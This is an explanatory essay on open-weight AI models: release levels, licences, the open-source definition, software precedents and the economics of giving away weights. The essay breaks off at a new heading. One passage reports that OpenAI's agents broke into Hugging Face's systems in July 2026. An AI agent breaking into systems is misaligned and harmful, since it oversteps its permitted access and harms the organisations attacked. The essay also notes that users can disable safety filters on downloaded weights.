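# Will the most useful AI systems be the most openly released, and who can build capable models as a result?

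## What does it mean to release an AI model openly?

An AI company releases a model openly when it lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the company's help. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI offers ChatGPT this way, but it also publishes a separate family of models called gpt-oss for anyone to download, as McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* points out.

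People arguing about AI often make two claims about open release. The first is that the most useful AI systems will be the openly released ones, because AI systems gain from wide reach and openness brings reach. The second is that restricting access to capable models fails, because someone will build them anyway. People use "open" and "useful" in several senses, and the strength of each claim depends on which senses they mean.

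### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units with connections of varying strength between them. Each weight records the strength of one connection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that during training the model makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, in a file that can run to several hundred gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other.

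Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which gives it general abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In post-training, developers shape the model for particular tasks and behaviour. They may train it further on a specialised dataset, such as radiological images, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer or, in fields such as mathematics and coding, that a program can verify as correct. Fine-tuning is the common small-scale form of post-training.

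The stages differ enormously in cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. AI Central describes fine-tuning a downloaded model for a specialised task within hours on one high-end chip, using a method called LoRA that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. This can only work for models small enough to fit on such a chip. Someone who downloads weights therefore starts after the most expensive stage, and if they modify those weights, they produce a derivative model.

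Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. Bengio and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its DeepSeek-V3 model on answers from its reasoning model R1, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding pre-training. Distillation requires the teacher's answers but not its weights, so other developers can reproduce some of a model's ability even if it stays on its developer's servers.

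### What a download allows

A customer who uses an API can do only what the provider permits, though this sometimes allows a lot. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that some providers offer fine-tuning through the API. But the provider can see requests, limit their number, track users for risky behaviour and retire the model. AI Central reports that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application that relied on them had to switch to another model or break.

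An organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own machines has none of these dependencies and can keep its confidential data on site. It can fine-tune the model for any purpose the licence permits and keep the same version running for as long as it likes. Researchers can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next piece of text, not just the words it finally produces. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if outsiders can run it on any input and obtain this full probability distribution. However, users of a downloaded model can more easily weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters, as Solaiman observes.

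Hardware limits who can exercise this control. The downloadable version of Meta's Muse Spark model has 816 billion parameters (essentially, weights), of which 42 billion are active at a time. NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks* reports that it runs on two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio computers, which a small firm could afford but most households could not. People without such machines can rent access from companies that host the model, so people often use open-weight models through an API too. Unlike with a closed model, many companies can offer the same open-weight model, and none of them can withdraw it for everyone.

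### Degrees of release

Solaiman, who worked at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, set out six levels of access to AI models in 2023, from fully closed to fully open. The table below adapts her scale by separating restrictive from permissive licences, because much of the current debate over the word "open" is about what people may do with weights they already have. The Muse Spark example comes from Fortune (2026), and the examples for the four steps below it come from Clubic's *Open source ou open weights*, a French survey of models and licences.

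| Degree of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Nothing, and they may not know that the model exists | The experimental OpenAI model that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, then unreleased |
| Selected partners | Chosen companies send requests through a private API | Meta's Muse Spark, as Meta first offered it to developers in April 2026 |
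| Public app or API | Customers send requests on the provider's terms | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Download, run and modify, within limits on who may do so or for what | Mistral Large 4 |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Download, run, modify and sell, with few conditions | Google's Gemma 4 |
| Weights, data and code | All of this, and also study how the developer made the model and rebuild it | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 |

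A model family can move along this scale quickly. Muse Spark launched in Meta's own apps in April 2026, but only selected partners could build on it. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta opened a paid public API for version 1.1 in July, the first time it had charged businesses for access to one of its models. In August Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, under a permissive licence, and in October it published weights under the name Muse Spark Open. It kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

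Openness is a property of a particular release, so labels such as "Meta's models" or "Chinese models" can mislead. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which tracks the models that scientific papers mention, marks a family as "mixed" when it contains both downloadable and closed releases, until there is evidence of which release a paper used. Companies also differ in what they gain from releasing weights. A chip maker such as Nvidia can benefit because chips are a complement to models, meaning that chips sell better when models become cheaper.

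The licence determines what someone who has the weights may legally do with them. The most common permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, were written for ordinary software and allow commercial use. Restrictive licences vary. According to Clubic, the Llama licence requires a company with more than a certain number of monthly users to seek a separate agreement with Meta, while Mistral requires companies that sell Large 4 as a hosted service to get a commercial licence. It is uncertain how enforceable these terms are. Software licences rest on copyright, and Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation argues in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a file of weights is basically data and contains nothing that copyright covers.

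### The Open Source AI Definition

"Open source" had a fairly settled meaning in software before AI companies began to use it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the software definition, published a counterpart for AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must leave everyone free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Because those freedoms mean little without the right materials, the developer must also provide:

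- the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The third item does not always require the data itself. In its answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that developers must share whatever data they legally can. They must also say where to get data that others can find or buy, but need only describe in detail the data that nobody may share, such as patient records. OSI argues that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on freely shareable data, and would exclude much of medicine. According to Clubic, some free-software advocates reply that nobody can really modify a model without knowing exactly what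 went into it.

The strength of each side's case depends on what outsiders want to do with the model. The weights and training code matter most for adapting it, as OSI's volunteer groups also concluded. But a description of the training data is a poor substitute for the data itself in an audit, such as one checking whether a model was trained on particular copyrighted books. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) therefore reserves a stricter label, "fully open source AI", for systems whose developers also release the complete training data.

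Most models that companies advertise as open fail even the more lenient test. Licence terms are one reason: a limit on the number of users, like Llama's, is incompatible with the freedom to use a system for any purpose. But missing materials seem to be the more common problem. Clubic gives figures from a catalogue dated 2 November 2026, in which 68 of the ranked open-weight language models have a recorded licence. Of these, 47 use Apache 2.0 or MIT, both of which OSI recognises. So roughly seven in ten have an acceptable licence, and what they usually lack is the training code and a proper account of the data. (Another 63 ranked open-weight models have no recorded licence, so the true share could be different.)

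Volunteers at the Open Source Initiative (OSI) tested its definition of open source AI on several models while drafting it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The OSI stresses that these results are not certifications. The models are also now old. In June 2026 the OSI (2026) announced a two-year fellowship whose work includes analysing newer releases such as Gemma 4.

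The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters more to some users than to others. IT-Online's *What is Open Weights?* (2026) reports OSI's argument that weights alone limit outsiders to superficial fine-tuning and give them too little information for uses such as healthcare or lending. AI Central agrees about regulated industries but finds that most organisations accept having only the weights, because they need to run and adapt a model, not reproduce it. In careful usage, a model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds, and open-source only if the release also includes the code and enough information about the data for others to study and roughly rebuild it. A model is closed if people can use it only through its developer's app, website or API.

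### Why a release is permanent

A developer that offers a model only through an API can block a user, add a filter or switch the model off for all outside users. Once the weights are public, the developer can delete its own download page, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working without any contact with the developer, and their owners can pass them on.

Even a limited release of weights is hard to contain. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, as Solaiman recounts. A licence does not solve the problem either. Google's licence for Gemma 3 reserves a right to cut off access, which may matter to a large company with a legal department, but using that right would not delete downloaded files, and the licence will not deter an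 anonymous user. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal restrictions on them for anyone trying to manage risks.

A developer can release a closed model later, but it cannot take back a model it has already published. Meta stopped opening its new models for a time in 2026, but Llama 4 stayed in circulation. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Newer models do overtake a published model over time, since its abilities stay roughly the same apart from what others add.

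### Three meanings of "most useful"

"Most useful" can mean most capable, or best at difficult tasks. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time. Any claim about the frontier should make clear whether it includes unreleased models, since a company may have a better model in-house than any it sells. People usually compare the capability of open and closed models by the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of measured performance and an open-weight model reaching it.

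"Most useful" can also mean most used, measured by people, requests or money. A business that wants to classify documents may not need a frontier model, as McGraw Hill notes, and may prefer a smaller one that is cheaper and faster. So the most capable model may not be the most used. Use is also harder to measure for open-weight models. A provider sees every request to its own API, but nobody sees all the requests to models running on private machines, and download counts record only how many copies were made, not how much they are used.

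The "most useful" model can also mean the one that other people use to build the most new things. Counting derivative models favours open-weight models almost by definition, because outsiders cannot modify weights they do not have. A fair comparison also has to include the products that developers build on closed models through APIs.

The claim that restriction fails because "someone will build it anyway" is also ambiguous about who will build it and when. "Someone" could be a rival company that can pay for its own pre-training, a small team that fine-tunes weights another developer has published, or a developer that distils a closed model through its API. They could build it next month or five years from now. If the only people who can follow are those who start from published weights, then withholding weights does restrict what gets built.

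## Why would wide reach reward openness?

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside the company's Llama 3.1 models. He argued that Meta's models had to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI* reported. He also favored openness because Apple's limits on what Meta could build for iPhones had made him wary of depending on another company's closed platform.

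Meta has since kept some of its models closed, but the argument does not depend on what Meta did next. It has four premises:

1. An AI system is worth more the more people use it and build on it.
2. Open release removes barriers of price, permission and location, so an open system reaches more people than an equally good closed one.
3. Some of this use comes back to the developer as tools, fixes and common standards.
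4. Closed rivals get less of this help and therefore lose ground.

If all four hold, the most useful systems will tend to be open. Proponents usually support this argument with examples from software, so we start there.

### Why Linux and Apache grew

Economists call the first premise a network effect. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. The effect is less direct for an operating system, because users attract programmers, whose programs attract more users.

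Users of open-source software can also improve the product itself. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, the economists Lerner and Tirole (2002) asked why skilled programmers would do this for free. They studied several projects, including Apache, a program that sends web pages to visitors' browsers. Apache grew out of a free program from the University of Illinois. People who ran websites were writing their own fixes for that program, but the university's staff had become slow to respond. In the mid-1990s Brian Behlendorf, who ran the server for Wired magazine's website, and six others set up a mailing list to collect the fixes and combine them. Anyone could suggest a change, a small group decided what went into the official version, and everyone who installed the next version got the accepted improvements.

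An earlier version of the paper, *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (2000), cites surveys in which Apache's share of publicly visible web servers rose from 31% in April 1996 to 55% in September 1999. But in a 1996 survey that also counted servers behind corporate firewalls, all open-source server programs together had only a 7% share. The public figures probably overstated how widely companies used Apache, at least early on.

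Lerner and Tirole explain the volunteers' behaviour with ordinary economics. A programmer contributes if the immediate and delayed benefits together exceed the value of the time spent. The immediate benefits are any salary and the value of fixing a problem the programmer personally has. The delayed benefit is a better reputation, which can lead to job offers or investment. Open code increases the delayed benefit because outsiders can see who wrote what and how hard it was. Programmers also want an audience, so they join projects that they expect others to join, and the same project can flourish or fail depending on those expectations.

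Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will help. In 1998 Netscape published part of the code for its web browser under the name Mozilla, and Lerner and Tirole report that outside developers made only about two dozen postings. They conjecture that the most interesting work was already done and that programmers did not trust a company to keep the code public. Mozilla later produced the Firefox browser despite this weak start. Successful projects generally had work that could be split into separate pieces, a leader whom contributors trusted, and visible credit for contributors.

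Open-source projects also tended to serve experts. Volunteers neglect documentation and easy-to-use interfaces because these do less for their reputation among other programmers. Gee (2026) acknowledges this limit in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, a memo that predicts open models will handle most AI use. Linux displaced commercial versions of the Unix operating system on servers but never displaced Windows on ordinary desktops, and OpenOffice never displaced Microsoft Office. Gee argues that this was because desktop customers cared mostly about things other than the code itself, such as file formats, familiar habits and compatibility with other programs. On servers, companies such as Red Hat also sold the support that volunteers did not provide.

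AI models have both kinds of customer. A developer who connects a model to a company's software is much like a server administrator, while someone who opens a chatbot on a phone is more like a Windows user. The Linux precedent is therefore much stronger for developers than for chatbot users.

### Android's open code and closed services

Android is a better precedent for consumer products, since billions of people use it without ever having seen its code. Google published that code under an open-source licence, while Apple reviews every iPhone app and controls the only official way to distribute them. *Platform Ecosystems* (2017) uses the two systems to illustrate a trade-off in which the more open one gained apps faster but brought in less revenue on the core platform. This supports the claim that openness attracts builders, but it gives much less support to the claim that closed rivals lose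 ground, because Apple could have fewer apps and still earn more.

Android is also less open than the comparison suggests. Anyone can use the free code, but it leaves out Google Maps, Gmail and the Google Play app store, and without these a phone can do very little, according to Linux Today's *Why Google Android software is not as free or open-source as you may think*. To include them, a manufacturer needs a licence from Google for each phone model. The licence is free, but the manufacturer has to pay an authorised factory to test the phone.

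Google also paid for some of Android's reach. Gee describes Android as a way to defend Google's search business, at a time when Google was paying Apple heavily to be the iPhone's default search engine. Google gave phone makers and mobile networks the operating system for free and shared advertising revenue with them, so it was effectively paying them to use Android. It is hard to say how much of Android's success came from the open licence and how much from these payments and Google's own apps.

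Google has kept more of Android's development to itself over time. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, it moved all Android development in-house in 2025 but continued to publish the resulting code. OSNews' *Google takes next big leap in killing AOSP* describes this as part of a gradual retreat from the open project and speculates that Google could eventually stop publishing new versions. Even if that doesn't happen, a company that opens a product to gain reach has less reason to keep it open once it has that reach.

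### Access and control

A platform's owner can grant access, which lets outsiders build products that work with the platform, and can separately give up control of the platform itself. Linux and Android combine the two. Palm granted access when it licensed its handheld operating system to hardware makers such as Sony, but it still decided how the system would develop.

Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, separately measured the effects of granting access to a platform and giving up control over it. He used data on 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004 to see how quickly new devices appeared as each owner's policy became more open. Giving independent hardware companies more access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Giving up control as well sped up development further, but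 this effect was about ten times smaller.

This is probably the most important evidence on the argument from reach, because a company can open a closed AI model to builders by selling API access while keeping the weights. If AI resembles handheld computers, most of the benefit of outside building is available without releasing the weights. *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* (Boudreau, 2017), a later study of early mobile computing, is consistent with this. It found that the most successful platform owners opened up to outside developers but continued to coordinate the whole system.

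This evidence has limits. Owners chose their own policies, so those who opened up may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The study counted new devices, which is a poor measure of their quality. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Downloaded weights allow some uses that no API does, such as running the model offline. A developer that releases weights also keeps full control over its next model, whereas a handheld company that gave up control shared decisions about its system's future. Even so, anyone who argues that reach requires open weights needs to explain why an API would not achieve most of it.

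### How models differ from software

The comparison with software is weakest on the third premise, that the developer benefits from other people's use of the model. A bug fix in Linux is a readable change to a few lines of code, which a maintainer can check, test and add without disturbing the rest of the program. Fine-tuning a model changes its numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them how the model's behaviour has changed.

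Improvements to weights also don't add up the way fixes to code do. Suppose one group fine-tunes a model to be better at law and another fine-tunes the same model to be better at chemistry. People sometimes average the weights of such models, which can work well but may lose some of what each group added. When the developer pre-trains a new model from scratch, the weights are different and the old modifications no longer fit, so thousands of people can improve a Llama model for their own purposes without making Meta's next model any better.

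Outsiders can still contribute tools. In *Open Weight Durability* (2026), the AI researcher James Betker agrees that this was valuable a few years ago, and gives the example of llama.cpp, a program for running models quickly on ordinary computers. But he thinks the benefit has shrunk, because most models are now similar enough to be swapped behind the same tools. He is thinking of tools such as harnesses, which let a model use other software and carry out tasks in many steps. A harness that volunteers build for one company's open model will usually work with its competitors' models too, including closed ones.

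The same goes for standards. A program written for Android will not run on an iPhone, which helps keep users on a popular operating system. Language models mostly take and return text, and many providers accept requests in the same format. Gee says that the cost of switching between APIs is effectively zero. This is somewhat exaggerated, since a business that changes models has to test its product again and may have to redo any fine-tuning. But that is little work compared with rewriting all of a phone's apps.

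Gee and Betker draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same fact, that customers can easily switch between models. Gee expects customers to send their work to whichever model is cheapest, which favours open models, while Betker sees little reward for the company that paid to train one. Both could be right, because easy switching may help open models as a group take business from closed ones while giving each developer little reason to release its own. The third premise holds only if the benefits go to the developer that bears the cost, and easy switching spreads them across the industry.

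Gee answers the point about weights well by arguing that ideas can be combined even if weights cannot. Several independent companies publish their models and methods, so each can learn from the others. They also work under different constraints. DeepSeek, for example, had limited access to advanced chips and developed more efficient training methods, which others then adopted. In Gee's view, open developers together explore more possibilities than any single closed company could.

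But closed companies can read the published work too. Gee accepts this and says only that they adopt it after a delay. Once a closed company has caught up, it knows everything open developers have published plus whatever it has discovered and kept secret. Open developers can recover some of that secret knowledge by distilling closed models, but this gives them a model's answers, not the methods used to build it. So shared research can keep open models improving quickly without giving them an advantage over closed ones.

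Language models also differ from Linux in cost. People can run Linux on a computer they already own at almost no extra cost, whereas every answer from a language model takes computation. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* considers it impractical to run locally. Even if each parameter were compressed to half a byte, the weights alone would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Open release has lowered the price, with RedMonk putting K3's cost at roughly half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a third that of the stronger Fable 5, but most people who want to use K3 still have to pay a hosting company.

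### A free app and a free download

A free app can reach far more people than published weights alone. Suppose two companies train models of the same size and quality. One offers its model in a free app and keeps the weights private, while the other only publishes its weights. Of a thousand people who want help writing letters, nearly all have a phone and can use the app. If 20 own a computer powerful enough to run the open model, and half of those are willing to set it up, that model reaches 10 people. These numbers are invented, but for a large model the real gap could easily be wider.

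A third company might then build its own free app on the open weights. The open model could reach as many people as the closed one this way, but somebody would have to pay for the app's computation. The third company would get the users and any revenue. It would also see users' requests and learn where the model fails, while the company that trained the model would learn very little. A developer can therefore learn more from running a closed app than from offering a model for download, at least where the app's privacy terms let it study what users ask.

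So wide reach does not require openness. It depends mainly on the price to the user, on how easy the product is to start using, and on distribution, such as whether an app comes installed on new phones. A company with enough money can provide all of these and keep its weights private. (Which models people actually use is a separate question, and one that needs data.)

The example changes if some of the thousand people cannot use the closed app at any price. They may live in a country that the company does not serve, or work at a hospital that may not send patient records to outside servers. A closed provider can also refuse a particular request. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to use closed models in its defense. RedMonk reports that the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model.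 For people in these situations, the second premise is true. They may be few compared with the users of a free app, but some of them need the model much more.

### The opposite prediction

Even when openness increases a model's reach, the developer has to decide whether the extra reach is worth what it gives up. According to Lerner and Tirole, a company gains from publishing code it could have sold only if the release raises its profit on a complementary product or service by more than it would have made selling the code. Likewise, an AI developer gains from releasing a model openly when the extra profit on complementary products and services exceeds the profit it loses by no longer being the model's only seller.

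A more useful model can attract more paying customers, which raises *P*. This implies that the more useful a model is, the more it earns when closed and the less likely its developer is to release it, contrary to the argument from reach. Lerner and Tirole noted in 2000 that the temptation to publish code is strongest for companies that are too small to compete or have fallen behind the leader. This suggests that AI companies will release weights while they trail and stop if they take the lead.

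Betker expects this even from companies now known for openness. He doubts that a Chinese developer would publish its weights if its models began to beat the best American ones. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, making the same point: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

The prediction can fail because *C* can also rise with usefulness. A better free model should help Nvidia sell more chips, and if that business is large enough, *C* could exceed *P* however good the model becomes. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, could make a similar, less direct case in 2024. The release of the best models may therefore depend on whether the companies that can build them earn their money mainly from models or from something else.

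*P* also depends on what customers could use instead. An extremely useful model can still earn little if an equally good one is free. A developer can charge mostly for its model's lead over the best open alternative. If that lead is small, keeping the weights private protects little revenue, so even a modest benefit could justify releasing them.

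## When does it pay a developer to give away weights?

Lerner and Tirole's rule weighs extra profit on complements against lost sales. For AI models, two other effects matter too. Outsiders' work may help the developer build a better model later, and the release may help its rivals. With these added, release pays when

*C* + *F* > *P* + *R*

where *C* is the extra profit on complements, *F* is the value of future gains from outsiders' work, *P* is the profit lost on selling access, and *R* is the cost of helping rivals. The cost of training does not appear, because the developer has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to release. But a company that plans from the start to give its weights away has to expect enough from *C*, *F* and any remaining sales to cover training too.

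### Commoditising a complement

Suppose a company rents out computers for processing legal documents. Each job costs the customer $10 for computing and $10 for access to another company's AI model. At $20 a job, customers order 100,000 jobs a month. If the model were free, the price would fall to $10 and customers would order 300,000. The computing company earns $2 profit per job, so a free model would raise its monthly profit from $200,000 to $600,000.

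Now suppose the company trains an equally good model of its own but, being new to the business, could earn only $300,000 a month by selling access. Giving the model away would bring in an extra $400,000 a month from computing, so the company should release it. If it could instead win all of the rival's customers at the old price, it would earn $1 million a month from access and should keep the weights private. Even then, a chip maker that earned $6 on each job would release the model, because it would gain $1.2 million a month by doing so.

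The software industry calls this strategy "commoditize your complement", which means making whatever customers buy alongside your product cheap and easy to replace. The newsletter A Letter a Day calls it "layer defense" and cites Nvidia, which is investing $26 billion in developing open-weight models, as an example.

The strategy depends on two assumptions in the example. The first is that the extra jobs run on the company's own machines. If half of them go to other computing companies, the gain falls to $200,000 and selling access becomes the better choice. The second is that the AI model is still expensive. If someone else has already released an equally good one, customers are already ordering 300,000 jobs and a second free model adds almost nothing to *C*. It also barely reduces *P*, since few people will pay for what they can get free, so the decision depends on *F*, *R* and smaller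 matters such as reputation.

There is some evidence that cheaper models increase sales of computing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) notes that after DeepSeek released R1, people used both open-weight and closed models more, and demand for computing did not fall. Many other things changed over the same period, so these trends do not show the effect of R1 alone. The same study warns that complements can lose their value too. For example, running models could become a more competitive business if Chinese chip makers reach sufficient scale.

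The complement can also be a service built around the model. *Open (?) AI* (2025), by the economist Leisten, compares two ways for a model's founder to make money. According to the summary by Jamison and Yu in *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), a founder with a closed model sells access to the model and its applications, while a founder with an open model gives it away and earns money from a complementary service, such as hosting or a partnership with a large business. Openness can be more profitable if the service earns enough on each customer and outside developers build enough applications to bring customers in. This result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real companies meet those conditions.

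*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that as the price of model output falls, profits are likely to move to products that are hard to leave, such as a service that stores an AI assistant's memory of earlier work. A developer that sells such a service could give away its weights and still keep customers who don't want to lose that memory.

### What a release costs

A developer that releases weights can still sell access to the model through its own API, but it then has to compete with hosting companies that paid nothing to train it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports Nagle and Yue's finding that open models cost about 84% less to use than closed ones, because many outside companies can offer them. This suggests that competition removes most of the extra a sole seller could charge, although the gap doesn't measure *P* directly because some open models are also cheaper to run.

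Some customers will pay the developer even when the weights are free. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* points out that certain buyers want a company they can hold responsible when something goes wrong, which they don't get by downloading the weights. A developer with many such customers loses less by releasing its weights.

Releasing weights can both help and hurt rivals. They can study the weights, fine-tune them or use them in a competing product, all of which adds to *R*. But a release can also force down rivals' prices. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price, and industry reports describe Chinese API prices as "anchored by DeepSeek" since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. Lower prices across the market hurt a company that depends on selling models, but they may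 be a reason to release for one that sells computing or uses other companies' models in its own products.

### Jamison and Yu's estimates

Few studies have tried to measure these quantities. Jamison and Yu, of the University of Florida, make the most complete attempt and conclude that companies open their models mainly for the sake of *F*.

In this analysis, the owners of AI models first choose how open to make them, and outside developers then choose which one to build on. The developers' work helps each owner improve its next model, which attracts more developers. An owner might therefore accept a loss today in return for a better model and more users later.

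To measure openness, Jamison and Yu read the documentation for each model and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on six items:

- whether the weights are available to download;
- how permissive the licence is;
- how much the owner discloses about the training data;
- how fully the owner describes the model's design;
- how easily outsiders can fine-tune it;
- how easily outsiders can run it.

The average of the six is the model's openness, *O*. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B scores 0.916, for example, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.416.

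The data contain 475 monthly observations of 95 open models from five owners (Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI) between July 2023 and October 2025. Adoption is the number of "children" a model gained on Hugging Face in a month, meaning new work that outside developers built on it. The median was 8 and the maximum was 534. Quality, *q*, is the model's score on a benchmark index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on a scale from 0 to 1.

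The adoption equation they estimated is

ln(*s*/*s*₀) = 11.111*q* + 6.453*O* − 14.923*qO* − 0.129*p* + other terms

Here *s* is the model's share of outside developers, *s*₀ is the share who chose none of the models in the sample, and *p* is the price of using the model through an API. The other terms account for differences between owners and months, whether the model is tuned to follow instructions, and how many children it had the month before. Better and cheaper models attract more developers.

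The term that multiplies quality by openness has a negative coefficient, so the benefit of extra openness shrinks as quality rises. The effect of a small increase in openness is 6.453 − 14.923*q*, which gives the values below. The last column applies them to a model that gains half a mark on one of the six items, which raises *O* by about 0.083.

| Quality of the model | Effect of openness on adoption | Change in *s*/*s*₀ from half a mark more |
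|---|---|---|
| 0.169 (median) | +3.93 | 39% higher |
| 0.43 | 0 | None |
| 0.575 (highest in the sample) | −2.13 | 16% lower |

Greater openness goes with much more adoption for a typical model in the sample, but with less adoption for the best ones. Jamison and Yu suggest that this is because people can run and fine-tune a weak model on their own machines, while a strong one needs hardware that most of them lack. That would explain why the benefit shrinks to nothing, but it less easily explains why more openness would drive developers away. The negative value may come from the equation, which forces the effect to fall in a straight line as models improve.

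The openness score is a more serious problem because every model in the sample gets full marks for its weights. Scores differ only in licences, documentation and ease of use, so the result cannot show what happens when an owner decides to publish weights or keep them private. The items for fine-tuning and running a model also depend partly on whether it works on ordinary hardware, so a large model can score as less open even if its owner withheld nothing. Hand-scoring also leaves room for inconsistency. The scoring rules give Meta's Llama licences half a mark, but the published examples give Llama-3.2-3B a full mark for its licence and Llama-3.1-70B a half.

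### The evidence for future gains

Jamison and Yu then tested whether a model's adoption improves its successor. Using 62 pairs of successive models, they estimated how the second model's quality depended on its size, the first model's quality, and the number of developers who had built on the first. Each additional developer was associated with an increase of 0.0005 in the second model's quality. A hundred more would therefore add 0.05, which is large compared with the median quality of 0.169. But the average model in this part of the data had only about 24 developers, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.012.

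This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and other explanations are possible. The regression does not control for the date, so some of the apparent benefit of adoption may be the industry's general progress. An owner whose model becomes popular may also spend more on the next one. Fine-tuned weights do not carry over to a newly trained model, which was also a problem for the argument from reach. Jamison and Yu have other routes in mind, such as published fine-tuning methods, data on which answers people prefer, and reports of failures. These could well help, but much of that material is public, so rivals can use it too.

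Finally, Jamison and Yu inferred the owners' motives from the levels of openness they chose. If an owner has chosen its level well, the cost of opening slightly further should equal the benefit. They divided that benefit into an immediate part, which depends on the value of each additional adopter now, and a later part, which comes from a better next model. The immediate benefits cover less than half of the current costs. The estimate for the later part was large and statistically significant, while the estimate for the immediate part was small and imprecise.

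Qwen was the only developer with a clearly positive immediate benefit, estimated at 0.622 per adopter in the study's units. The estimates for Meta and Mistral were close to zero. DeepSeek's was 0.379, but it was so uncertain that the true value could be zero or much larger than Qwen's.

Nobody observed the costs, so Jamison and Yu inferred them. They assumed that each adopter was immediately worth 2.5 units to the owner, then chose the costs that would best explain the observed openness if owners cared only about immediate profit. When they used those costs to estimate an adopter's immediate value, they got 0.0303, about an eightieth of what they had assumed. They considered feeding the new value back in and repeating the process until the assumed and estimated values agreed, but the calculation was unstable.

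They also tried other starting values. With 5 in place of 2.5, the main cost parameter doubled from 105 to 211, as it should if only the units had changed. With 1, it should have fallen to about 42, but it fell to 0.0016. This suggests that the data provide little information about the size of the costs. It is somewhat reassuring that the later benefits were still needed to explain the owners' choices in every version. However, the calculation allows for only two kinds of benefit, so if a company releases weights to recruit researchers or to hurt a competitor, that motive may be counted as a future gain from outsiders' work.

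The study offers reasonable evidence that immediate income does not explain why these companies are so open, but much weaker evidence that outsiders' improvements do. Because it leaves out every company that considered the same trade-off and kept its weights private, it is a poor guide to whether the next frontier model will be open.

### Why the incentive falls near the frontier

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) offers more direct evidence because it examines which models companies release openly. The further a model outperformed its rivals, the less likely its owner was to open it, as one would expect if *P* grows with a model's lead. Models from large technology companies were more likely to be open, which fits the idea that *C* matters, since those companies have other products to sell.

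These are correlations, and the data predate most of the strong Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026. Jamison and Yu see a similar pattern in their open-weight sample, where models closer to the frontier are less open on average.

Habibi also built a theory in which a company that owns a model weighs faster technological progress against immediate income. It predicts that owners with a medium share of the applications that could use the model will be the most willing to release it. An owner with few applications has little use for faster progress, so it would rather sell access. If an owner controls nearly all of the applications, few outsiders are left who could contribute much. An owner between these extremes has enough products to benefit from progress, and there are enough outsiders to help produce it.

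The theory holds only if outsiders respond to a release. Habibi found that research-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, increased after Meta released its first LLaMA model.

### When openness helps customers leave

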